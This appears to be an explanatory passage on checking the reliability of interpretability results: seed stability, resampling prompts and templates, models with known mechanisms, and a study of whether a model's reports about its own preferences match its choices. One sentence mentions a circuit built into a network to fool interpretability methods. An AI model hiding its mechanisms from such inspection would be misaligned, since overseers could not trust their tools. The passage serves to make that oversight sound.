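A researcher who picks the best of thousands of dimensions will pick partly by luck, as happened in Roh and colleagues' experiments with 50 questions per subject. Testing the choice on new prompts corrects for this, but the test is less informative when the new prompts closely resemble the ones used to choose.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate with a variance and separates several sources of change, including the sample of prompts, new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased prompts. The study varies the sample by bootstrapping, which means redrawing from the same prompts with repeats allowed. Bootstrapping alone can't show that a result depends on the wording of a template, because every redrawn sample uses the same template. The study covers three tasks, including the name task and subject–verb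 agreement, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a measure of stability for $K$ runs with different random seeds:

$$\text{Seed-Stability}=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Align}(\mathcal F_i,\mathcal F_j).$$

Here $\mathcal F_i$ is the set of features or components that run $i$ finds, and $\mathrm{Align}$ measures how similar two sets are. For rankings of dimensions, it could be the overlap between the top 100. If the three pairs among three runs overlap by 80%, 70% and 60%, the stability is 0.7. Two random lists of 100 out of 4,096 would overlap by about 2.4%. The review also recommends varying the method's settings within reason and paraphrasing the input. But a stable ranking can be wrong. Sorting dimensions by magnitude would probably be very stable, whatever output we wanted to explain.

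The number of examples can matter far more in one case than in another. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) fits maps that carry interpretability tools, such as probes, from one model to another, and measures how much of a tool's performance each map recovers. The researchers repeated this with five seeds, each of which redrew the prompts that define the tools and the prompts available for fitting the map. Across seeds, average recovery ranged from 14% to 65% for a map fitted on ten questions from the ARC science test, but only from 99% to 108% for a map fitted on 16 prompts about refusing requests. However, the worst of the 500 individual runs behind the refusal averages recovered only 44%.

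The study also found that its intervals were two to three times as wide when it resampled whole models instead of pairs of models. Pairs that share a model tend to do well or badly together, so 100 pairs provide less evidence than 100 independent observations. Likewise, if we test a ranking on 1,000 sentences from five templates and want to generalise to other sentences, we should resample the templates.

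### Models with a known mechanism

Repeating a method shows whether its results are consistent, but not whether they are right. Comparing methods doesn't show which one is right either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To find out which methods are right, we need to test them on a model whose mechanism we already know.

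Compiled transformers, such as the one that counts "x" characters, have known mechanisms. Conmy and colleagues used two of them to test three methods that search for circuits, and the methods didn't fully recover the known circuits. But those circuits listed the connections that matter when their values are set to zero, while the methods used or approximated resampled values. Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the connections that matter under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of components. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly. The correct circuit therefore depends on the choice of ablation, even when the mechanism is known.

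Success on these models is weak evidence that a method will work on large trained ones. The test models are tiny, and a compiler can give each variable its own coordinates, which would make ranking dimensions much easier than in a model whose features spread over many dimensions. A known mechanism can also be designed to mislead. Makelov and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and colleagues, who built a circuit into a trained network to fool interpretability methods.

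Researchers can also train a model to have a known property. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, but the training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. They call its reports faithful if they correlate with the weights its choices imply, so this is faithfulness of what a model says about itself, not of an attribution. After 1,000 training steps, the implied weights correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the implied weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

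They froze these two versions and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on each for one new character. Repeating this for other characters gave 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. The faithful reports had emerged without any training on reporting. They then used integrated gradients to score every output dimension of the adapter, once for making choices and once for reporting. Attribution similarity, the cosine between the two lists of scores, averaged 0.34 for the models with faithful reports and 0.08 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36.

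To check the scores, Atkinson and colleagues ranked the adapter's weight matrices on one task, switched on only the top ones and tested the model on the other task. Models with faithful reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Part of this advantage doesn't depend on the ranking, because randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in those models.

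The experiment supports using integrated gradients to compare two tasks within a model, because scores that were mostly noise would be unlikely to separate two groups that differ in a known way. It doesn't validate the rank of any single dimension. The researchers knew which models reported accurately, but not which dimensions made them do so, and their causal check switched whole matrices rather than single dimensions.

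The comparison is also weak because every model with faithful reports used the later frozen version, and every other model used the earlier one. Something else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could explain the difference, and the interval doesn't account for this because it covers variation between characters, not between training runs. Atkinson and colleagues say the method separates groups of models, not individual models. The standard deviation among the faithful models was 0.26, so a model one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as the average for the others.

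### Checks for a ranking of dimensions

The checks below start with the cheapest.

1. State the output, the prompts, the layer, the token position and the reference value. This rules out a disagreement that exists only because two rankings answer different questions.
2. Test the ranking on new prompts, including paraphrases and other templates. This rules out dimensions that came first by luck or respond only to one wording.
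3. Repeat the whole procedure with new samples and seeds, and report an interval for each score and the overlap between the top places. This rules out an order that is mostly noise.
4. Compare the top dimensions with random ones of similar magnitude, and with the coordinates of a randomly rotated hidden state. This rules out a result that any large dimensions, or any axes, would give.
5. Compute the ranking again on a model with random weights and, if it comes from a probe, with random labels. This rules out a ranking that reflects the architecture, the input or memorised words.
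6. Replace the top dimensions with their averages and with values from several other prompts. This rules out an effect that depends on one unnatural value.
7. Replace the whole hidden state with the one from the contrasting prompt. If this has no effect but replacing a single dimension does, the dimension may be acting through a dormant pathway.
8. Remove the top dimensions together as well as one at a time, and by different amounts. This helps rule out low scores that are due to backups or counterweights.
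9. Run the same method on a model with a known mechanism, using the same kind of ablation to define the right answer. This rules out a method that can't find the right dimensions even in an easy case.
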